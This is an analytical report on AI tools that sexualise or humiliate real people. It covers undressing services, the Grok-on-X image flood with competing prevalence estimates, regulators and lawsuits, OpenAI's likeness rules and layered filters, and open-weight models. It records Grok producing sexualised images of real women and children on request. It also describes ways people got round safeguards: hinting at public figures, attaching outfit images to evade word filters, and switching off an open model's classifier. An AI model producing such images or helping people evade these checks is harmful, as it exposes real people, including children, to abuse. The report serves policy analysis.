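Services on Telegram often return after a removal. ISD found that bot descriptions often include instructions on where to go if the bot disappears, sometimes with a link to a backup. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found a user who regretted losing unused credits when a service disappeared and hoped it would come back, as another service used to. The evidence for websites is less direct. Operators with several domains can lose one and continue on the others, and Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes the services as tenacious and adaptive between August 2025 and March 2026. But this doesn't prove that the same owners reopen closed sites. Researchers would have to follow a group of closed sites and identify who ran any replacements.

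The main argument for concentrating on suppliers such as Cloudflare, Google and Apple is that they are easier to find than the owners of these sites and apps, and one decision by any of them could affect many services at once. Gibson and colleagues point to earlier research on spam, in which investigators halted a network after finding that all its profits passed through three banks. Pressure from payment companies also helped to change the rules at Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and the loss of a single provider closed MrDeepFakes.

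The spam precedent is weaker here because most undressing sites already take cryptocurrency. Hosting is also easy to replace. ISD expects operators to move quickly to other companies, so several suppliers would have to act together and keep doing so.

Losing a simple paid service could be a real obstacle for people who cannot make these images themselves, though critics can also reply that customers do not need these sites. Open-source models accounted for most of the production in the forum study by Cui and colleagues, and San Francisco acknowledges in its own complaint, quoted by KQED, that older models without safeguards "continue to circulate online". But 4chan attracts people with technical skills, and Medeiros and colleagues found that its users look down on commercial services. Even there, many people cannot make the images themselves, and only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image led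 to an image or a tool to make one.

If undressing sites closed, their users could still turn to general-purpose image editors. ISD found such tools in articles recommending the best undressing apps, and Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to change women's clothes to bikinis. The amount of abuse that closing the sites would prevent therefore depends partly on how reliably mainstream services refuse the same requests.

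## Grok on X: an image tool inside a social network

Grok is the best-documented case of a mainstream service that did not reliably refuse such requests. Elon Musk's company xAI introduced the chatbot in 2023 and in December 2024 built it into X, the social network Musk had bought in 2022. People can use Grok privately through an app, a website or an assistant inside X. Anyone can also mention Grok's public account in a thread on X, where everyone can see the answer.

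### The flood and the first restrictions

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, TechSpot reported. In late December it released a tool that let X users edit pictures on the network with one click. Use rose sharply on 29 December, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), and grew further after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account produced more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

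Many users were asking Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. On 5 January, one woman posted "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself. The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

X tightened the rules twice. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day), it limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Futurism pointed out that paying users could still undress people, and WIRED reported that Grok's website was still making graphic sexual images for free. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*,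 X also said Grok would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis and similar clothes, but only where such images are illegal.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the changes reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the assistant inside X. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Of the three example images, the 14 January rule covers the bikini edit and presumably the fabricated nude. It does not cover the humiliating scene, because the woman in the gutter is fully dressed.

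### Request, production and publication in one reply

On X, a user needs only one step to do what took four with older tools. The software is already part of the network, and the photograph is often there too. A user can reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to change her photograph, and Grok's account posts the result in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues argue that producing an image, distributing it and targeting a person have become a single act.

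A man who asks Grok in a public reply to undress a woman in a photo publishes the result, whether or not he wanted an audience. On older services, he could keep the picture to himself. The woman can come across it under her own post, and other readers can see both the picture and the request that produced it, which they can reuse. Grok posts the picture as soon as it is made, so moderators can't step in first and any check has to happen before Grok posts. Fontana and colleagues recommend a check that considers the original photograph, any reference pictures and the whole conversation, since a request to change an outfit may look harmless on its own.

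On X, xAI's model generates the image and Grok's own account posts it, whereas the customer of an undressing site downloads the image and posts it himself. This probably makes it harder for xAI to claim immunity under Section 230.

One advantage of the abuse being public is that the thread shows which account requested the image and outsiders can count the results, which they cannot do with a private undressing app.

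### Counting the January images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January. This is the most widely quoted figure. The group based it on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made on X in that period. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised.

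The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broad definition, counting any image that showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The researchers did not see the requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether the person existed, had agreed to the edit or was already wearing a bikini. Fontana and colleagues describe the estimate as covering millions of images "of real people", which is more than the Center established. Given what users were asking for, many of the estimated three million images must have been synthetic intimate images, but nobody knows how many.

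The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which the group scaled up to an estimate of 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group used the same definition of *sexualised* for these pictures, so a realistic picture of a child in swimwear could count. It did not class them as illegal abuse material, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing any such material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but the study does not support that description.

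Some of Grok's output may well have been illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that its researchers saw dark web users sharing criminal images, including topless pictures of girls, which the users said they had made with Grok. This evidence is separate from the sample and depends on the users telling the truth about their tool. Of the 101 pictures in the sample, 29 were still public on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood.

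For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The research group AI Forensics used 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images, and 81% of those images showed people who presented as women. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, put the sexualised share at 85% after a 24-hour analysis. The spread from 41% to 85% is not surprising, because the results cover different days and categories, but all of them point to a very large amount of sexualised material.

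### What still got through

The only large academic count began after both restrictions. X refused Fontana and colleagues official access to the data, so they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026, collecting 2.04 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images from 50,041 could still be retrieved.

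An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced it. One researcher reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full set. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Both figures rest on guesses about consent, since nobody could verify who was asking.

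The true rate could be somewhat higher. X or its users may have deleted some of the worst pictures before the researchers could retrieve them, but the rate would have stayed below 6% even if every missing conversation had qualified. It is harder to put an upper limit on the number of cases the model missed, because the researchers checked only 100 of the conversations it had cleared. If it wrongly cleared one in a hundred, the study missed about 470 cases.

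The confirmed requests often combined several kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Share of confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removed or nudity increased | 42.2% |
| A particular costume swapped in | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or another person added | 25.5% |
| Pose or camera angle changed | 20.2% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |

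X had promised in January to stop much of this. The low figure for swimwear fits the earlier finding that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but allowed other revealing clothes. Perhaps X blocked certain familiar requests without checking the finished picture. For a costume swap, users typically attached a second picture of the outfit, so their written request might contain nothing for a word filter to catch.

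Of the people targeted, 80.9% were feminine-presenting, and 85.9% of the conversations had a single target. The model labelled 22.7% of targets as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities. Musk was among the most frequent named targets. On a test set, only 52% of the model's public-role labels were correct. Fontana and colleagues call the share of private individuals conservative because the model may have put some of them in other categories. It may also have labelled other people as private individuals, so the figure shows that private people were targeted but doesn't measure their share well.

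A small group of users made much of the material. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and nine people accounted for about a fifth. Suspending repeat requesters could therefore achieve more on X than banning the busiest promoters of undressing services would on Reddit, where activity was far more spread out. X had limited the feature to subscribers, so it should have had payment details for these users.

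It is tempting to set the 65% from January beside the 3% from March and conclude that the restrictions worked. The two numbers measure different things:

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Unit | Images | Conversations with a generated image |
| What counted | Any photorealistic sexualised person, real or invented | An explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
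| Result | 65% | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The first study counts images of invented women in bikinis, but the second does not. Under the second definition, the figure for the January images would be less than 65%, perhaps much less. Fontana and colleagues have no matching sample from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. The fall in total volume after 8 January is better evidence that the restrictions had some effect.

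Later reports show that problems continued, though the evidence varies. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. The material could just as well have been old images that nobody had removed as new ones. Later that month, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a report that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That share includes fiction and consensual material, but it suggests how much business xAI might lose by becoming stricter.

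*X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material. The New York Times found in its own experiment that users were still sharing such material on X, including items authorities had already flagged. In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Reuters had found Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented. The article does not date Reuters' tests, so they are weak evidence about Grok's behaviour in October.

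### Safeguards and staff

Grok's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three people for most of 2025, according to the Washington Post's reporting on internal documents. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, cites this reporting and contrasts the team's size with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. The staff count may leave out moderators employed by X. Women suing xAI claim that it failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle concludes that the company either removed the guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

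The documents and the lawsuit are not neutral evidence about motive. But by late January, Grok was not responding to most requests for bikinis. If X could do that within weeks under pressure, it could presumably have done so before the release.

The company has mostly put the responsibility on users. An X spokesperson said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok makes images only when a user asks and refuses anything illegal under local law. He also said that "adversarial hacking" may make Grok do something unexpected, and that the company fixes the problem when this happens.

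Musk's denial covered only nude pictures of children, while most of the public criticism was about pictures of women and children in bikinis. Obeying local law also does little to protect a woman in a country whose law does not cover the edit. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times's request for comment on its estimate. A week earlier, X had said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

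A victim who finds the picture can report it, but X has a poor record of acting on such reports. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported intimate images through X's channel for non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. X quickly removed the images they reported as copyright violations.

### Regulators and prosecutors

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, X has to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. These duties cover both intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

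The Act focuses on what users encounter on a platform, which left a large gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because the law did not cover that form of generation. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. That month it also announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok on X from their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert.

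On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints, setting aside the duties specific to children without ruling on them. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), X had by then fixed a flaw, raised by Ofcom, that let some unverified accounts see pornography that should have been restricted to adults. The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, so fixing it does not settle the original complaint. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It must first publish provisional findings and let X reply, which it had not done by October.

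The European Commission's case is about what X did before the flood of images. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest services to assess each year the "systemic risks" they create and to take measures to reduce them. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, traces these duties to Articles 34 and 35. A platform must also do a separate assessment before introducing a feature with a critical impact on those risks, and send the report to the Commission.

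The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X did the separate risk assessment before launch. Failing to assess the risks is itself a breach, so the Commission does not have to determine how many of the three million pictures were illegal or non-consensual.

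Vergnolle argues that X failed at the first step because none of its three published annual risk reports mentions Grok as a potential risk. She identifies three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X had to include it. One of the reports called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed. She writes that the assessments cannot be very effective if platforms may choose which of their integrated products to assess.

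The argument is persuasive for a chatbot that answers in X's own threads, but less obviously so for the separate app and website. Annual reports written before December 2025 could not have assessed an editing feature that did not yet exist, but the separate assessment before launch is meant to cover such features.

Other cases suggest that the Commission takes these reports seriously. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that Temu's assessment relied on general information about online commerce rather than on its own service (Sarah K, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, 2026). On 3 December it announced preliminary findings against Meta, partly for not adequately assessing tactics that scammers use repeatedly (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A report that omits a product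 looks at least as weak as one that treats it too generally. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Grok investigation was still open in early December, when the EU's new ban on AI systems that undress people in images began to apply. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the one it already had.

Data protection authorities treat making a picture of someone as a use of that person's data. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes investigations by the Irish and British authorities and a warning from the Italian one. The Irish authority is examining, among other things, whether X had a lawful basis for processing the data and had built in data protection from the start. This approach could cover pictures that nobody posts, which platform rules tend to miss.

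French ministers reported X to prosecutors in January and called the content "manifestly illegal", according to Zeale. By March, prosecutors suspected Musk of having encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. Musk's bikini post and Bier's announcement of record engagement fit this theory but do not prove intent.

State authorities in the United States have pursued some Grok users. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reports several arrests for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, some of which followed reports from X. He links to an announcement by South Carolina's attorney general about four men. xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools in court.

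### Lawsuits by victims

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised Grok images of her. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. This argument depends on the victim having accepted the terms, so it should be much weaker against a woman who has never used X or Grok and whose photograph someone else uploaded.

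A group of women has brought a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California, seeking to sue on behalf of others in the same position. xAI wanted them to reveal their names, but the judge refused, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Naming them would also have linked them to the pictures they were suing over. The court has since declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. These rulings are procedural and don't decide whether xAI is liable.

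In September 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). Her allegation raises questions about Grok's training data as well as its users' requests. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on abuse material. If those accusations proved true, xAI could hardly blame only its users for such images.

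In July, xAI sued one of its own users over child sexual abuse material made with Grok, while it was itself a defendant over such images. Masnick mocks the contradiction. A user who asks for an illegal picture can be at fault, but that does not settle whether the company should have released a tool that would make the picture and post it for him.

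## OpenAI's likeness rules, from DALL·E to Sora

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, built more safeguards into its image and video models than xAI did into Grok, and it publishes some of its own test results. Its rule about whom the models may depict has changed several times since 2023. OpenAI first tried to keep famous people out of its images, then allowed them unless they objected, and later launched a video app in which, officially, only people who had agreed could appear.

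### Refusing famous names

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2023, made pictures from written descriptions. It posed little risk to private people, because it had never learned their faces. But an early version could reliably depict famous people, and sometimes did so when the user had asked only for "a famous pop-star", according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

OpenAI added checks at several points to prevent likenesses of real people. ChatGPT declined some requests, and a blocklist held the names of specific public figures. ChatGPT also rewrote requests to remove names, so that Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii became "a political leader" on the beach. A classifier then checked the finished pictures and removed any that showed public figures. The first three measures would not have been enough, because testers had obtained pictures of recognisable public figures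 by hinting at who they were.

OpenAI then tested the system with 500 requests for public figures, written by its GPT-4 model. In the early version, 2.5% of the images contained a public figure. In the launch version none did, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. OpenAI also tried 500 harder requests from its trial users. About 0.7% produced a public figure, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image system refused another 29.0%. The rest produced images without a public figure.

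### Allowing them unless they object

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator that could alter uploaded photographs, so users could make images of private people. OpenAI also began allowing images of adult public figures, who could opt out (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025)). It wanted to permit uses in education, history, satire and political speech. Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company also did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection.

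OpenAI had a different kind of rule for private people. According to its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), users could not edit a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. But this was a condition of use, and nobody had to prove that the person had agreed.

An opt-out also helps only people who know about it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) remarked that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know they could.

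### Cameos and the end of Sora

OpenAI was more careful with video. When it released its first video model, Sora, in December 2024, it let only some users upload pictures or videos of people, as it explained in a letter to a US senator. It released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with a social app for sharing the videos.

The app's main protection was the "cameo". New users recorded themselves from several angles and while speaking, then chose who could put them in videos (Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025)). The system was supposed to block videos of all other real people. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people and did not let users turn one video into another. If these checks worked, nobody could have used Sora to make any of the three example images, because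 the woman in them had never recorded a cameo.

People with a cameo could see every video that included them, even other users' drafts, and could delete any of them or withdraw their permission. A stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

In *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), OpenAI described a looser rule that let users make videos from photographs of family and friends after declaring that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to cameos, but it again relied on the uploader's declaration of consent, much as some undressing websites do.

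The looser rule did not last long. The next day, OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora. The app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI set developers' access to end on 24 September (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used, so it is not evidence that consent-based rules fail commercially.

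Sora may yet return under another owner. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks between OpenAI and a start-up founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and Dropbox's former finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up wants to sell tools to film-makers. According to a Chinese summary by Yang (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, the two sides had not settled terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself. If it does, it may also decide whom Sora can depict.

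### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban non-consensual intimate content, harassment and defamation. They also forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This wording does not distinguish between famous and private people. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the 2025 opt-out list. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image model released in April, mentions neither the list nor an identity filter.

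The rules plainly forbid the fabricated nude. The bikini edit might not count as intimate content, but a realistic one breaks the likeness rule because it could pass for a real photograph. The same applies to the humiliating scene. But if the user turned that scene into a cartoon or labelled it as fake, only the ban on harassment would apply, and a filter could not easily distinguish cruelty from a joke between friends.

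Google's written policy is similar. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery. It also bans deceptively impersonating someone, "living or dead", without disclosure. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Neither company explains in its policy how a user would prove consent.

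### How a request passes through the checks

Suppose a user uploads the woman's photograph to an image service and asks for the bikini edit. A service with every kind of check would handle it in this order:

1. **Prompt check.** Software reads the request before the image model receives it and refuses if the words break the rules. This is cheap, but an abusive request can use innocent words.
2. **Check of the uploaded photograph.** A second model looks at the picture and the text together. It can tell that the picture shows a real adult, or a child, without knowing who it is.
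3. **Identity filter.** The service converts the face into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to the faces on a stored list. If it is close enough, the service treats the two as the same person and blocks or restricts the request. A filter can also search the text for names, as DALL·E 3's blocklist did.
4. **Classifier on the output.** Another check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. It can catch nudity that neither the request nor the photograph gave away.
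5. **Reporting.** Anyone who finds a picture that got through can complain, and the company can remove it or suspend the account.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 has the first, second and fourth of these, according to its system card. In 2025, OpenAI published results for one version of the photograph check. Its classifier recognised 99% of the realistic pictures of people in a test set, and about 90% of the pictures it flagged showed a realistic person. It classified only 77.6% of adults as adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

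A woman can't report a picture she doesn't know about, and she may not know about one made in a private ChatGPT conversation. If she does find it, OpenAI may be able to help identify where it came from, because the company adds an invisible watermark to pictures from Images 2.0 and has internal tools for recognising its own output.

OpenAI's published results for sexual content, and for all banned content in the newest model, are as follows:

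| Test by OpenAI | Violating content avoided or caught | Legitimate requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o images, erotic content, 364 examples from human testers | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o images, erotic content, 927 automated examples | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| Sora 2, sexual content using a person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, all categories, standard mode | 96.1% | Not published |
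| ChatGPT Images 2.0, all categories, thinking mode | 87.5% | Not published |

The rows can't be compared directly, because OpenAI changed both the test and the measure. For Images 2.0, it generated 3,112 pictures from requests designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the pictures broke them. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught another 60, leaving 27 that neither caught. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of attempts ended safely, but this figure includes all the pictures that would have been harmless without any filter. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws, it produced violating pictures much less often, but the filters caught a smaller share of them.

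Stricter checking also blocks more legitimate requests. On the erotic examples from human testers, adding ChatGPT's own refusals to the filters raised the share of safe results from 97.1% to 97.9% but lowered the share of legitimate requests that got through from 91.2% to 88.4%.

OpenAI made all these measurements itself, using deliberately difficult requests, so they don't measure how many abusive images its users obtain. Outsiders would struggle to find out because the company's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". WIRED's report that people had used ChatGPT to put women in bikinis is evidence that it allowed some of these edits.

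### Matching faces one to many, or one to one

An identity filter gets less accurate as the list of protected people grows. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. This rate is purely illustrative and doesn't come from OpenAI or any other company. Suppose also that each comparison is independent of the others. The chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of *n* protected faces is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*:

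| Faces on the list | Chance of wrongly matching an innocent upload |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | About 1% |
| 100,000 | About 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | About 63% |

With 10,000 celebrities on the list, a service that received a million innocent uploads a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them, or 1%. Staff or a second check could perhaps handle that many. With a million faces on the list, the service would wrongly flag most innocent uploads. To get back to 1%, the software would have to make only one mistake in 100 million comparisons. The company could require a closer match before blocking anything, but the filter would then miss more of the people it was supposed to protect. These figures also assume that mistakes are independent, which is too simple. Relatives look alike and some faces resemble many others, so the filter would wrongly flag the same users repeatedly.

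A blocklist therefore suits celebrities, because there are few of them, good pictures of them are easy to get, and their names often appear in the request. A list of a million faces would cover only a tiny fraction of private people. The woman in the example images would also have to join the list at every company whose model could be used against her, and do so before anyone targeted her.

A consent rule avoids the long list. The service first checks whether the upload shows a real person, which doesn't require identifying them. If so, it refuses unless that person has agreed. It checks the agreement by comparing the face in the photograph with the face of the person who claims to have given it. This is a single comparison, so the false-match rate stays at one in a million however many people use the service. But a false match does more damage here, because it lets an impostor through instead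 of blocking an innocent user. The service also has to check that the person consenting is really there and isn't a video played to the camera. Sora's cameo recording was roughly this kind of check, but OpenAI published no error rate for it.

The disadvantage of requiring recorded consent is inconvenience. Somebody who wants to brighten a wedding photograph will not ask forty guests to record themselves. OpenAI made this kind of family use possible in March 2026, when it relaxed its rule from recorded consent to a declaration by the uploader. A company could instead require verified consent only for edits that change a person's body, clothes or behaviour, and not for edits to brightness, but it would need a filter that can tell these edits apart.

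### King, Cranston and the dead

Sora's best-known failures involved famous people and no nudity. Within three weeks of the launch, users had made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying racist things. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking his likeness.

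Other families had the same trouble. Zelda Williams asked the public to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. Kelly Carlin-McCall, whose father was the comedian George Carlin, got daily emails about such videos and called the effort to fight them "overwhelming, and depressing" (Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025)). Other videos showed Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair.

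These videos were possible because OpenAI had left the dead out of its ban, as Futurism pointed out. The system card had promised to block public figures and real people without mentioning this exception. OpenAI defended the depiction of historical figures on the ground of "strong free speech interests", but accepted that estates should have the final say. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear who counted as a historical figure and whether OpenAI would decide each request separately. (In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death.)

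Bryan Cranston's case was different because the *Breaking Bad* star is alive and had never agreed to appear. OpenAI's rule already covered him, but users could still generate his face and voice. After he alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards, in a joint statement on 20 October reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). It also promised to deal with complaints quickly, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

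Futurism doubted that OpenAI would have acted on King without public pressure. This criticism seems fair for the dead, since OpenAI chose to make an exception for them and kept it until families complained. In Cranston's case, the company had the right rule, but its filter did not enforce it. He too got a remedy with help, in his case from a union and two large talent agencies. A private woman would not have that help if a colleague generated a video showing her drunk in a gutter.

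Filters also deal badly with humiliating content. A classifier can recognise a naked body, but a scene of a man shoplifting is degrading only because of who he is and because it never happened. None of the categories in OpenAI's published Sora 2 results covers humiliation. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, told Fortune (2025) that women were being harassed with fetish content that OpenAI's nudity restrictions did not stop.

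### Opt-out or opt-in

The best argument for the opt-out rule OpenAI adopted in March 2025 is that it lets a satirist depict a president, or a teacher show Martin Luther King Jr. at a lectern, without asking permission. An opt-in rule would let the president block the satire, and few politicians would agree to be mocked.

The argument for the exception is weaker than it looks, because an opt-out lets even the president block images of himself by filling in a form. The politicians who most dislike ridicule are presumably the most likely to opt out. A rule about the kind of picture would protect satire better than a rule about the person shown. OpenAI's current wording goes some way towards this, since an obvious caricature confuses nobody. News needs the exception even less, because newspapers have little honest use for an invented photograph of a real event.

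Performers object that an opt-out puts the work on them. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News (2025)). A performer would have to follow every new model and object to each one. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, the performers' side called opt-in "the only way to do business".

The case for opt-in is even stronger for private people. Satire of the powerful doesn't require realistic pictures of an unknown woman, and she is unlikely to hear of an opt-out form until somebody has already made a picture of her. The drawback of opt-in is mainly inconvenience to other users. The choice is closer for public figures, and allowing caricature without consent but requiring consent for realistic images seems better than either opt-in or opt-out alone.

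Opt-out and opt-in systems can both involve storing people's faces. For an opt-out to work on unnamed photographs, people who want to be left alone have to give the company their faces. With opt-in, only those who want to appear hand over their data, as Sora's users did when they recorded their faces and voices. OpenAI's own policies forbid its customers to build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, so it could hardly add private people to a blocklist unless they had asked to join. Storing faces is also risky because people can't change their faces after a theft, as they could a password. OpenAI could promise to delete users' data when Sora closed, but a blocklist has to keep every face for as long as the protection lasts.

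## Openly released models and files trained on one person's face

OpenAI checks requests on its own servers, where users can't remove the checks. The filters that come with an open-weight model are separate programs, which users can leave out when they run the model on their own computers. The developer never sees their requests, so it can't refuse them or suspend anyone. It also can't recall copies of the model after releasing it.

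The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier to block sexual images. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), anyone who downloaded the model could easily turn the classifier off, and the company had no practical way to enforce its terms.

A developer therefore has to act before release, and on the model itself. It can filter the training data or apply concept erasure, then test how easily further training undoes these measures. It can also offer the model through its own servers first and fix problems before anyone can download a copy. Kamachee and colleagues looked for such precautions in the documentation of ten popular open video models. One model's documentation mentioned filtering sexual material from the training data, in a single sentence, and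 another's reported testing for sexual content. None mentioned a staged release or a test of what happens after further training. The researchers read only English documents, and only one of the ten developers replied when asked, so some may do more than they publish.

### How a small file adds a face

Most of an image model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Retraining all of them to teach the model one new face would be slow and would produce another file as big as the original. The usual shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small correction to them:

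W′ = W + BA

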